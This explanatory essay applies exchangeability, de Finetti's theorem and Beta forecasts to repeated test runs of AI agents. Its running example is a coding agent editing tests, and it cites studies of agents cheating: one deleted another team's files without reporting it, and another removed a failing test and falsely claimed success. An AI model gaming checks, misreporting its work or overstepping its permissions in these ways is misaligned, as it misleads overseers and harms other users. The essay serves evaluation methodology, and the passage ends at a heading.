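# Exchangeability and de Finetti representations for repeated trials of an AI system

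## What counts as a repeated trial of an AI system?

A series of observations is exchangeable for a person who considers the same results equally probable in any order. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used this idea to explain how people learn about future cases from past ones, and Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, still start from it. People who test AI systems rely on exchangeability, mostly without naming it, whenever they run a system many times, count how often it misbehaves, and expect a similar rate in later runs.

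Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models, began publishing counts of this sort in December 2026. Part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps by issuing commands to a computer, cheat on ordinary work. The testers repeated each variant of a scenario five times. They counted it as cheating if the agent tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%. At the other end of the list, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI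 and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

These percentages alone don't justify forecasting that GPT-6.2 Astra has about a 0.8% chance of cheating on its next run, or that Gemini 3.8 Flash has rather better than even odds of doing so, though both forecasts may be right. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%, but the sensible forecast would then depend heavily on which scenario came next. The number of runs matters too. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the data are consistent with rates that differ more than sixfold. The next run may also take place in somebody's office, on a task that resembles none of the 25 scenarios. Whether the old runs are relevant to the new one depends on what a run consists of and which differences between runs the forecaster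 considers important.

### One run, from prompt to score

Suppose a coding agent is asked to repair a faulty function in a program. The task files include tests, short programs that check whether the function returns the right answers, and the agent passes when every test succeeds. It can pass honestly by repairing the function, or it can edit the tests so that they succeed whatever the function does. A run scores 1 if the agent edits the tests and 0 otherwise.

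Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes the general failure, reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It happens outside laboratories. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one session, the agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted one that it had failed to convert, and announced that the tests were converted. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of public complaints about AI agents published by Reward Hacking in the Wild, labels 45 of 3,607 incidents "test tampering". These user reports are unverified, and the collection doesn't count uneventful runs, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a given run goes wrong. Estimating that chance requires running the agent repeatedly and scoring every run.

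A trial is one run of the system, scored 1 if a given behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. Each trial starts from a prompt, the initial input to the system, together with any instructions and task files. The system is built on a language model, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in an ordinary test they stay fixed from one trial to the next.

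Given the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program then samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats. Some tokens spell out commands, such as opening a file or running tests. The computer carries out each command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. A trial in which an agent takes many such steps before stopping is called an episode. Because each sampled token becomes part of the input for all later draws, one unlikely token near the beginning can lead to a quite different episode.

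A setting called temperature governs how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with the temperature $T$ as a divisor:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the coding agent has reached a point where only two tokens are plausible. At temperature $T = 1$, the token leading to the faulty function has probability 80% and the one leading to the test file has probability 20%, so the odds are 4 to 1. At $T = 0.5$ the odds become $4^2$ to 1, or 16 to 1, and the chance of turning to the test file falls to about 6%. The same weights and prompt therefore produce different rates of behaviour at different temperatures.

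According to Cohere's guide *Temperature*, setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness, so the model always returns the same output. Anthropic tells developers that its own models' results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. Both claims may be true, since each company is describing its own service, but a tester should assume some variation until repeated runs have come out identical.

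When the episode ends, a judge scores it 1 or 0. The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple program. For the coding agent, a program could compare the test files before and after the run, which works as long as the task gives no legitimate reason to change them. This would have failed in Zhang's case, where the task was to change the tests, so someone had to read what the agent did. Efroni points out that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and proposes tasks with planted cheats that a program can detect automatically. A measured rate of test editing is strictly the rate at which the judge reported it. If the judge changes partway through a series, the rate can change even if the agent's behavior does not.

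### What may differ between two trials

No two trials of an AI system are the same in every respect. Useful repeated trials share whatever the tester wants to learn about, but each has a fresh random draw. Computers generate these draws from a starting number called the random seed. Cohere lets developers fix the seed so that repeated requests yield the same tokens, which helps with finding faults but not with estimating a rate. If the seed worked perfectly, a hundred runs with one seed and one prompt would provide no more information about the rate than a single run.

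Of the ways trials can differ, a change of prompt is the most likely to matter. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the baseline instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more under the strictest instructions. Pooling the runs under all three prompts would give a rate somewhere in between that describes none of them well.

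Tools matter because an agent cannot edit tests without permission to write to the files. Under the stricter prompts in Kouremetis's experiment, cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test equipment, so taking away one tool may change how an agent cheats as well as how often. Memory matters too, because some agents keep notes between runs. An agent that finds a note about a shortcut from the last run does not start under the same conditions.

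Finally, the model itself may change. Cohere warns that updates behind the scenes may invalidate a seed, so identical requests sent in March and June can test two different models. Developers also change what a tester can control. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026), a version of Anthropic's interface from October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature or either of two related sampling controls, even to its default value. Testers who need those controls have to stay on the older version.

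A tester could list differences between trials indefinitely, such as the hour of the day or the load on the servers, and would ignore most of them. Ignoring a difference means judging that it doesn't affect the probabilities of the outcomes.

### Beliefs about a series of trials

Probability here is a degree of belief. If a tester's probability that the coding agent will edit the tests on its next run is 0.3, the tester considers 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. Two testers with different information can hold different probabilities for the same run without either being mistaken. On de Finetti's view, as Fortini and Petrone explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), probabilities attach primarily to observable events, such as the result of the next trial. An unobservable quantity like the agent's "true rate"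 is a tool for predicting future results from past ones.

Beliefs change as results come in. A prior is the distribution of belief over some unknown before the results, and a posterior is the distribution after them. Bayes's rule connects the two. For any hypothesis $H$,

$$P(H \mid \text{results}) = \frac{P(\text{results} \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(\text{results})}$$

so a hypothesis gains belief when it made the results more probable than the forecaster had expected overall. Two trials are independent if learning the result of one leaves the probability of the other where it was. Trials are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when each has the same probabilities and none carries information about another.

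Now suppose that the tester plans three trials of the coding agent with the same prompt. There are eight possible records, from 000 to 111. Three of them contain exactly one edit: 100, 010 and 001. Three contain exactly two: 110, 101 and 011. The trials are exchangeable for this tester if

$$P(100) = P(010) = P(001) \quad \text{and} \quad P(110) = P(101) = P(011)$$

In a longer series, any two records with equal numbers of 1s must also have equal probability. Exchangeability requires only that the order of the results not affect their probability. It does not determine what those probabilities are, or make one edit as likely as two. If a tester suspected that the agent keeps notes and so becomes more likely to cheat once it has learned how, they would consider 011 more probable than 110, and the trials would not be exchangeable for them.

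I.i.d. trials are always exchangeable, because multiplying the same factors in a different order gives the same product. The converse fails, and a coin is enough to show it. Shalizi (2012), in *Exchangeable Random Sequences*, supposes a coin that lands heads either 75% of the time or 25% of the time, with equal odds on the two cases. Before any toss the probability of heads is one half. Let the first toss land heads. The 75% coin was three times as likely to produce that, so the odds are now 3 to 1 in its favour, and the probability of heads on the second toss is

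$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{5}{8}$$

The first toss changed the forecast for the second from 1/2 to 5/8, so the tosses are not independent. Their order still makes no difference. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the odds on the 75% coin are $3^{2h-n}$ to 1, where the exponent is the number of heads minus the number of tails.

Daniel Roy works through another case, Pólya's urn, in lecture slides on exchangeable sequences. The urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, and after each draw the ball goes back in along with a new one of the same colour. A particular record of $n$ draws, $s$ of them the first colour, has probability $s!\,(n-s)!/(n+1)!$, so again only the count matters. For three trials, with 1 standing for heads, the first colour or a test edit, the possibilities compare as follows.

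| Number of 1s | Records | Independent, rate known to be 1/2 | Coin of unknown bias | Pólya's urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1/8 | 7/32 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 1/8 each | 3/32 each | 1/12 each |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 1/8 each | 3/32 each | 1/12 each |
| 3 | 111 | 1/8 | 7/32 | 1/4 |

All three columns are exchangeable, and in each the probability of a 1 on the first trial is 1/2. After two 1s in a row, the probability of a third is 7/10 for the coin and 3/4 for the urn. In the column with the known rate, it stays at 1/2 no matter how many 1s have come before.

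If a tester treats the trials as independent with known probabilities, no result can change the forecast, so testing is pointless. Fortini and Petrone note that, in general, the probability of the next observation under independence is the same whether or not one knows the earlier ones, so nothing is learned from them. When engineers call their test runs i.i.d., they usually mean that the runs would be i.i.d. if the agent's rate of editing tests were known. Because nobody knows that rate, each run is evidence about the next.

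This kind of dependence requires no causal link between the runs. The coding agent's first run may leave no trace on the machine and have no effect on the second. But both come from the same weights and prompt, so a tester who sees an edit in the first learns something about what they share. Fortini and Petrone make the same point about an urn of unknown composition: the composition is fixed, not picked at random, and the probabilities describe how an observer learns about it from the draws.

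A forecaster needs the next trial to belong to the same exchangeable sequence as the earlier ones. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) says that if one believes the future to be exchangeable with the past, then knowledge gathered from the past can inform the future. De Finetti's theorem gives that inference its mathematical form. Testers can check whether they hold this belief by imagining an old result swapped with a future one. If the agent edited the tests in trial 4 but not in trial 11, would they have thought the reverse any more or less probable beforehand? With the same prompt, tools and model version, and no memory between runs, most testers would say no. If the model had been updated after trial 10, many would hesitate.

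## How does exchangeability turn past trials into a forecast?

Suppose the tester has run the coding agent 100 times with one prompt, has never seen it edit the tests, and considers run 101 exchangeable with the others. That judgement makes the old runs relevant to the new one, but it doesn't determine the probability that the agent will edit the tests on run 101. De Finetti's theorem describes all the beliefs the tester could hold at this point, and each belief gives a forecast. The theorem concerns infinite series, so the tester must also be willing to treat the 100 runs as the start of a series that could continue indefinitely under the same conditions.

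### The theorem and its proof

Write $X_i$ for the result of trial $i$, and let $k$ be the number of 1s in a particular record $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If an endless series of 0/1 trials is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution $F$ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every $n$ and every record,

$$P(X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_n = x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, dF(\theta)$$

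The expression inside the integral is the probability of the record if the trials are i.i.d. with rate $\theta$, with a factor of $\theta$ for each run that edits the tests and $1-\theta$ for each run that doesn't. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of the latent parameter $\theta$, weighted by the mixing distribution $F$. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) therefore loosely describes an exchangeable series as a mixture of independent ones.

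For the coin of unknown bias, $F$ puts half its weight on 1/4 and half on 3/4, so the integral is a sum of two terms. That case is a mixture by construction. Pólya's urn is more surprising, because nobody chooses a rate before the first draw and the urn's contents change after every draw. Its draws are still exchangeable, so by the theorem they have the same probabilities as i.i.d. draws at a rate $\theta$ picked once at random before the first draw. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, $F$ is uniform.

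*De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) reproduces a short version of the proof by Heath and Sudderth, which uses an urn. The proof treats a record of the first $m$ trials as the start of a much longer series of $N$ trials, with each of the $N$ results written on a ball in the urn. If $j$ of the balls are marked 1, exchangeability makes every ordering of the balls equally probable, so the first $m$ results behave like $m$ balls drawn at random without replacement. For any finite $N$, the probability of the record is therefore exactly an average, over the possible values of $j$, of the probability of drawing that record from such an urn.

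Now let the urn grow. Drawing with replacement gives a different result only when the same ball comes up twice, and in $m$ draws from $N$ balls the chance of that is at most $m(m-1)/2N$. If half the balls are 1s, the probability of drawing three 1s in a row from an urn of 10 without replacement is

$$\tfrac{5}{10}\cdot\tfrac{4}{9}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

against 0.125 with replacement. From an urn of 1,000 it is 0.1246. Draws with replacement are i.i.d. with rate $j/N$. So as $N$ grows, the probability of the record comes as close as one likes to an average of $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{m-k}$ over the distribution of the fraction $j/N$.

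The probability on the left-hand side stays the same as the urn grows, because it concerns only the first $m$ trials. The fractions all lie between 0 and 1, so by Helly's selection theorem their distributions approach a limit $F$ along some sequence of growing urns. In the limit the error disappears and the formula holds exactly. $F$ is unique because the probability of a record of $m$ 1s is the average of $\theta^m$. The tester's beliefs about unbroken runs of edits therefore fix all the moments of $F$, and on a bounded interval the moments determine the distribution. The argument needs an endless series of trials. For a finite series, the formula may hold only approximately, or fail.

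The theorem also covers results richer than a 0 or a 1, which testers often record, such as a grade, the number of steps or the whole transcript. According to *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023), de Finetti extended it to real numbers in 1937, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage generalised it in 1955 to a much more abstract class of results. The latent parameter is then a whole distribution over possible results instead of a single rate. Lester Dubins and David Freedman constructed a counterexample in 1979, but it uses a space of results far stranger than any a tester would record.

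### From the latent parameter to a forecast

The proof also shows what $\theta$ means. $F$ is the limit of the distribution of the observed frequency, and Fortini and Petrone give the stronger result that the frequency itself converges to $\theta$ with probability one. A tester who is unsure about $\theta$ is therefore unsure what share of runs would contain an edit if the runs went on forever. This does not establish whether anything inside the trained model corresponds to that share.

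$F$ serves as the prior for $\theta$. A tester who has never thought about priors, but has definite and exchangeable beliefs about runs, already has one, because those beliefs determine $F$. The forecast then follows from Bayes's rule. Divide the probability of the old record with one more 1 at the end by the probability of the old record alone:

$$P(X_{n+1} = 1 \mid k \text{ edits in } n \text{ runs}) = \frac{\int \theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dF(\theta)}{\int \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dF(\theta)}$$

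This is the mean of the posterior distribution of $\theta$. After two heads, the coin of unknown bias gives $(\tfrac{1}{64}+\tfrac{27}{64})/(\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}) = 7/10$, as before.

The formula also rules some beliefs out. The probability of an edit on any one trial is the average of $\theta$, written $E(\theta)$, and the probability of edits on two given trials is $E(\theta^2)$. The covariance of the two trials is therefore

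$$E(\theta^2) - E(\theta)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\theta) \geq 0$$

In an infinite exchangeable series, the covariance between any two trials equals the variance of $F$, so trials are never negatively correlated. They are uncorrelated only if $F$ puts all its weight on one value, which means the rate is known.

We can also prove without the theorem that the covariance between trials cannot be negative if the series can be extended without limit. Let each trial have variance $v$ and each pair covariance $c$. The number of edits in $N$ trials has variance $Nv + N(N-1)c$, which cannot be negative, so $c \geq -v/(N-1)$. If the series can be extended without limit, this holds for every $N$, so $c$ cannot be below zero. Otherwise, $c$ can be negative. Suppose a tester is certain that exactly one of two runs will contain an edit but has no idea which. The two runs are exchangeable and perfectly negatively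 correlated, but no third run could join them in an exchangeable series.

An edit can therefore never lower the forecast for later runs, and a clean run can never raise it. A tester does not regard the runs as part of an infinite exchangeable series if they feel that the agent is "due" an edit after a long clean stretch, or if they expect the developer to fix the fault as soon as it appears.

### The Beta forecast

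To get numbers, the tester has to choose $F$. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ for two positive numbers $a$ and $b$. Multiplying it by $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ gives another Beta distribution, with $a+k$ in place of $a$ and $b+n-k$ in place of $b$. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so

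$$P(X_{n+1} = 1 \mid k \text{ edits in } n \text{ runs}) = \frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

The prior works like a record of $a+b$ earlier trials, $a$ of which were 1s. In Pólya's urn, the starting balls correspond to these earlier trials. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) derives that an urn starting with $a$ balls of one colour and $b$ of the other has a $\mathrm{Beta}(a, b)$ mixing distribution. The forecast is the first colour's share of the balls now in the urn.

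With $a = b = 1$ the prior is uniform and the forecast is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous by applying it to the sunrise. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts that Laplace counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of recorded history and put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. The trials remain exchangeable under this rule even though the forecast changes after each one. For example, the record 1011 has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac24\cdot\tfrac35 = \tfrac1{20}$, and 1110 has the same probability, $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac15 = \tfrac1{20}$.

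For the coding agent with no edits in 100 runs, the rule gives 1/102, or just under 1%, for the next run. The tester can also put a bound on $\theta$. The posterior density is $101(1-\theta)^{100}$, so the probability that $\theta$ is at most $u$ is $1-(1-u)^{101}$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/101} \approx 0.029$$

After a hundred clean runs, this tester is therefore 95% sure that the long-run rate is below about 2.9%, a much weaker assurance than many people would take from a perfect record.

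A uniform prior has definite consequences for observable results, even though it can seem to express no opinion. It makes every possible number of edits equally probable, so before the first run the tester must consider 100 edits in 100 runs exactly as probable as none. Zabell uses this fact to explain why the same rule holds for draws without replacement from a finite urn when all compositions are equally probable. Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived that result in 1799, and the philosopher C. D. Broad derived it again in 1918. The probabilities of the counts completely determine an exchangeable series, and the uniform prior and the urn both make all the counts equally probable, so they describe the same series.

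Few people who have watched coding agents would consider 100 edits in 100 runs as likely as none. A tester who expects a rate of around 10% might choose $a=1$ and $b=9$. After the same 100 clean runs, the forecast is 1/110, close to the 1/102 from the uniform prior. A moderate amount of data has much more influence on the forecast for the next run than any reasonable Beta prior of this kind.

### What a clean record leaves to the prior

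The prior matters far more when the question concerns a long stretch of future runs. Suppose the agent has now completed 1,000 runs without an edit, and its developer wants to know the chance of getting through the next million equally clean. Under a uniform prior, the probability of $n$ clean runs is $1/(n+1)$. The chance of $m$ more after $n$ is therefore

$$\frac{1/(n+m+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

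For $n = 1{,}000$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ this is about 0.1%. Even for only 1,001 further runs it is exactly one half.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces objections to this result from Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's champion in England, to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who wrote that such low confidence in a general law "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". A uniform prior gives zero probability to the hypothesis that there are no exceptions, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving that hypothesis half the prior probability and spreading the other half uniformly.

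For the coding agent, Haldane's prior puts half its weight on $\theta = 0$ and spreads the other half uniformly from 0 to 1. A thousand clean runs have probability 1 if $\theta = 0$ and probability 1/1,001 under the uniform half. They therefore raise the odds on $\theta = 0$ from even to 1,001 to 1, which is a posterior probability of 1,001/1,002. The next table compares this prior with three others after the same 1,000 clean runs. The last column shows how the forecast would change if run 1,001 contained an edit.

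| Prior on $\theta$ | Chance of an edit on the next run | Chance that the next million runs are all clean | Chance of an edit on run 1,002, after an edit on run 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 1,002 | 0.1% | about 1 in 500 |
| Beta with $a = b = 1/2$ | 1 in 2,002 | 3.2% | about 1 in 670 |
| 1% on $\theta = 0$, the rest uniform | about 1 in 11,000 | 91% | about 1 in 500 |
| 50% on $\theta = 0$, the rest uniform | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 1 in 500 |

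The same record supports a chance of 0.1% or of 99.9%, depending on the prior, and even a 1% weight on $\theta = 0$ brings it to 91%. But a single edit removes most of the disagreement. An edit is impossible if $\theta = 0$, so observing one reduces that hypothesis's probability to zero and leaves only the uniform part of the prior. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) makes the same observation about general laws. One edit raises the forecast chance of an edit on the next trial about two thousandfold for the tester with half the weight on zero, and roughly doubles it for the tester with the uniform prior.

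Neither prior follows from exchangeability, so a tester needs other reasons to choose one. By the theorem, every exchangeable series has a mixing distribution, and every distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 produces an exchangeable series when used in the formula. A tester who adopts the uniform prior also assumes that all counts are equally probable. One who adopts Haldane's prior also assumes an even chance that the agent will never edit the tests, however long it runs.

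The tester's knowledge of the system can help determine how much prior weight to put on $\theta = 0$. If the test files are read-only and the agent has no way around that, zero deserves a good deal of weight. If the agent can write to them, exactly zero is harder to defend, because the temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero, although some samplers cut off the least probable tokens. The difference between zero and a tiny rate has little practical effect. A rate of one in a billion would leave a 99.9% chance of a clean million runs, so a prior with half its weight on such tiny rates would give nearly the same answers as Haldane's. The main disagreement is over how much weight to put on rates too small for 1,000 runs to detect.

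Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, have long had this problem, and some avoid committing to a full prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor state only beliefs backed by strong evidence, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in a given range. They then search all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one with the lowest chance of failure-free operation. Suppose a tester will say only that $\theta$ is 90% likely to be at most 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 clean runs, their formula gives a worst-case chance of about 36% that the next 1,000 will be clean. The uniform prior gives 50%, and Haldane's gives 99.95%.

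The worst-case prior puts all its weight on a few isolated rates, and nobody would sincerely believe it. Salako and Muhammad treat it as a cautious reading of the evidence, and they point out that the caution is relative, because a different claim about the same software can have a different worst-case prior. The method suits deciding whether to release an agent, where overconfidence does more harm than delay. It is less suitable for forecasting, because a tester who always reports the worst case will usually predict more failures than occur.

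### Stopping early and leaving runs out

Testers seldom stick to a number of runs fixed in advance. They stop when the budget runs out or when they think they have seen enough. The stopping rule does not affect the posterior as long as the decision to stop depends only on the results so far and on factors unrelated to $\theta$.

Two testers have the same uniform prior. One plans 100 runs and sees two edits. The other plans to stop at the second edit, which comes on run 100. Given $\theta$, the first tester's result has probability $4{,}950\,\theta^2(1-\theta)^{98}$, because there are 4,950 ways to place two edits among 100 runs. The second tester's result has probability $99\,\theta^2(1-\theta)^{98}$, because the last run must be an edit and the other edit can fall on any of the first 99 runs. Bayes's rule divides by the total probability of the result, so the constants 4,950 and 99 cancel.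 Both testers end with the same posterior and the same forecast of 3/102.

Many statisticians object to this. A classical significance test depends on how often a procedure would produce results at least as extreme as those observed, which in turn depends on when the procedure would have stopped, so the two testers could report different significance levels for identical records. The objection reflects a reasonable worry that somebody could keep running the agent until the results looked good. But the full record includes all the runs it took to get there, and the chance of getting strongly misleading results this way is limited. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that the record will ever favour a given rival hypothesis by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however long the tester continues. Readers with different priors may still reach different conclusions, so it is worth publishing the counts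 along with the posterior.

A tester might discard every run in which the agent edits the tests, perhaps on the grounds that the set-up must have been faulty, and continue until there are 100 clean runs. This tester will eventually report 100 clean runs for any $\theta$ below 1, so the report is no evidence about $\theta$, and a reader who knew the procedure would keep the prior unchanged. A reader who didn't know would put the probability of an edit on the next run at 1/102. If the tester had discarded 10 runs, the complete record would be 10 edits in 110 runs, and the forecast would be 11/112, almost 10%.

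Leaving out a run is harmless if a server failed before the agent received its prompt, because the failed run contains no evidence about test editing. Excluding runs that time out is riskier. If an agent tends to edit the tests only after many failed attempts at an honest repair, its dishonest runs will be longer than average, and a tester who drops every run that times out will drop too many of them. The rule for leaving out a run has to be unrelated to what the run would have shown. Publishing only the best of several batches also violates this requirement.

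### A current use with language models

The Beta forecast is already used to score language models. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, October 2025) proposed it as a replacement for Pass@k, a common score that estimates the chance of at least one correct answer in a given number of attempts. The paper assigns each question its own unknown probability of a correct answer, with a uniform prior. If a language model answers a question correctly $k$ times in $N$ trials, the estimate for that question is $(k+1)/(N+2)$, which is again the rule of succession. The language model's score is the average of these estimates over all the questions. The posterior also provides a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability. For graded answers, the paper replaces the Beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, its counterpart for several categories.

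An evaluation of the method used 30 problems from each of four mathematics competitions. Twenty models answered every problem 80 times at a temperature of 0.6, with a different random seed for each of the 80 trials, for a total of 192,000 runs. For 11 of the models, the evaluation then measured how many trials it took for the ranking to match the one from all 80 trials and stop changing. On problems from the Harvard-MIT tournament, the new method took 44.2 trials on average, compared with 69.5 for the best version of Pass@k. On problems from Brown University's olympiad, the new method took 27.1 and Pass@k took 48.5. On one of the other two sets, from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the ranking did not settle reliably within 80 trials under either method.

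The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its own ranking after 80 trials served as the standard of correctness. Hariri and colleagues also prove that a uniform prior always ranks models in the same order as their plain average accuracy. Averaging the results would therefore have needed just as few trials, so the gain in speed doesn't come from Bayes's rule. The posterior adds a measure of uncertainty, and their simulations show why that is useful. They used biased coins to simulate models, and two of these models had true scores of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials on each of 30 questions, the method put these two in the right order only 83.7% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199 trials. They advise declaring no winner while the intervals overlap and adding trials until the intervals are narrow enough, which the argument about stopping rules permits. They also warn that a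 tester could exaggerate a model's performance by cherry-picking priors or samples.

A tester could apply the same arithmetic to the coding agent by scoring test edits instead of correct answers. Hariri and colleagues also tried priors built from an older version of a model, again with artificial models. A few old trials per question improved the ranking of the updated versions when new trials were scarce. With 16 old trials per question, the old results outweighed the new ones for too long and made the ranking worse.

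With uniform priors, however, their method treats each question separately, so 80 trials on one question do not affect the estimate for another. This matters little in mathematics, where each question has 80 trials. Gray Swan's tests have only five runs per variant. If the agent behaves well in all five, a uniform prior gives a 1/7 chance of misbehaviour on the next run, even if the agent has behaved perfectly on a hundred other prompts.

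## What if the trials use different prompts?

Most testers would want the results from those hundred other prompts to count as evidence, but less than a hundred more runs on the same prompt would, because an agent that leaves the tests alone in one task may edit them in another. Ordinary exchangeability doesn't allow this partial weighting, so de Finetti introduced a weaker symmetry that does.

### Why knowing the prompt matters

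Suppose the coding agent has two tasks, one with precise instructions and one whose instructions don't specify what the function should return for some inputs. There is some reason to expect the agent to cheat at different rates on the two. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, includes 145 unambiguous programming problems and 9 ambiguous ones, and all the models tested hacked far more often on the ambiguous ones.

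Let the tester's probability of an edit be 0.30 for the ambiguous task and 0.02 for the precise one, and suppose for simplicity that no further results would change either figure. With one run of each task,

$$P(\text{edit on the ambiguous task only}) = 0.30 \times 0.98 = 0.294$$

$$P(\text{edit on the precise task only}) = 0.70 \times 0.02 = 0.014$$

Swapping the two results makes the record 21 times less probable, so the runs are not exchangeable.

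Now suppose a colleague tosses a fair coin before each run to choose the task, and tells the tester only the scores. Every run then has a 16% chance of an edit, and the order of the scores no longer matters. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) describes the same arrangement with two urns and a hidden coin that picks one of them before each draw.

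Trials with different prompts can therefore still be exchangeable, as long as the forecaster can't tell which prompt produced which result. A tester could make the trials exchangeable again by discarding the prompt labels, but the resulting forecast of 16% would be about half what it should be for the ambiguous task and eight times what it should be for the precise one.

### Two similar coins

De Finetti took up this problem in 1938. Trials are partially exchangeable if they are exchangeable within each kind but not across kinds. Fortini and Petrone translate his example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, one may treat all the tosses as a single exchangeable series. If they are completely different, there are two separate series, and tosses of one coin give no information about the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one coin still affect the forecast for the other, but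 less directly than its own tosses do. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) describes this as de Finetti's account of reasoning by analogy.

Trials of the same object can be of different kinds. De Finetti's examples include one coin tossed by two people, or at different temperatures and air pressures. Trials of one model with two different prompts are likewise of two kinds, and so are trials in testing and in real use.

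Suppose that prompts A and B could each be run endlessly, and that the tester considers the runs partially exchangeable. The extended theorem gives each prompt its own latent parameter, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and puts a joint distribution $F$ over the pair. For a record with $k_A$ edits in $n_A$ runs of A and $k_B$ edits in $n_B$ runs of B,

$$P(\text{record}) = \int \theta_A^{k_A}(1-\theta_A)^{n_A-k_A}\;\theta_B^{k_B}(1-\theta_B)^{n_B-k_B}\; dF(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

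All the runs are independent given the two rates, so $F$ determines what the tester can learn about B from runs of A. If the two rates are independent under $F$, runs of A are no evidence about B. If $F$ puts all its probability on pairs with $\theta_A = \theta_B$, the formula reduces to the ordinary theorem and all the runs are exchangeable.

The coin of unknown bias can illustrate the cases in between. Take two such coins, each landing heads either 75% or 25% of the time with equal odds, and let $m$ be the probability that they have the same bias. After one head on coin A, the probability of another head on A is 5/8, as before. The probability of a head on coin B is

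$$\tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{m}{4}$$

This probability is 5/8 if the coins are certain to match, 0.575 if $m = 0.8$, and 1/2 if $m = 1/2$, when A carries no information about B. If $m$ is below 1/2, a head on A makes a head on B less likely. This can happen between two kinds of trial, but not within an infinite exchangeable series, where the covariance between trials is never negative. A tester might expect something similar with two prompts if they suspect that the agent has one of two bad habits and that each prompt brings out only one of them.

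More tosses of A help only up to a point. Even if the observer tossed coin A until its bias of 75% was beyond doubt, the forecast for B at $m = 0.8$ would rise no higher than

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$$

Tosses of A can't settle the remaining doubt, which is whether the coins match. Similarly, after a million runs on one prompt, a tester is still unsure how the agent behaves on another. Tossing B itself enough times can make the doubt about B as small as we like. Fortini and Petrone show more generally that the records of other kinds stop adding information about a kind only in the limit, as its own record grows indefinitely. Before that, if the joint distribution expresses what the forecaster believes, a forecast that uses all the kinds has an expected squared error no larger than one that uses a single kind.

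### Prompts drawn from a common distribution

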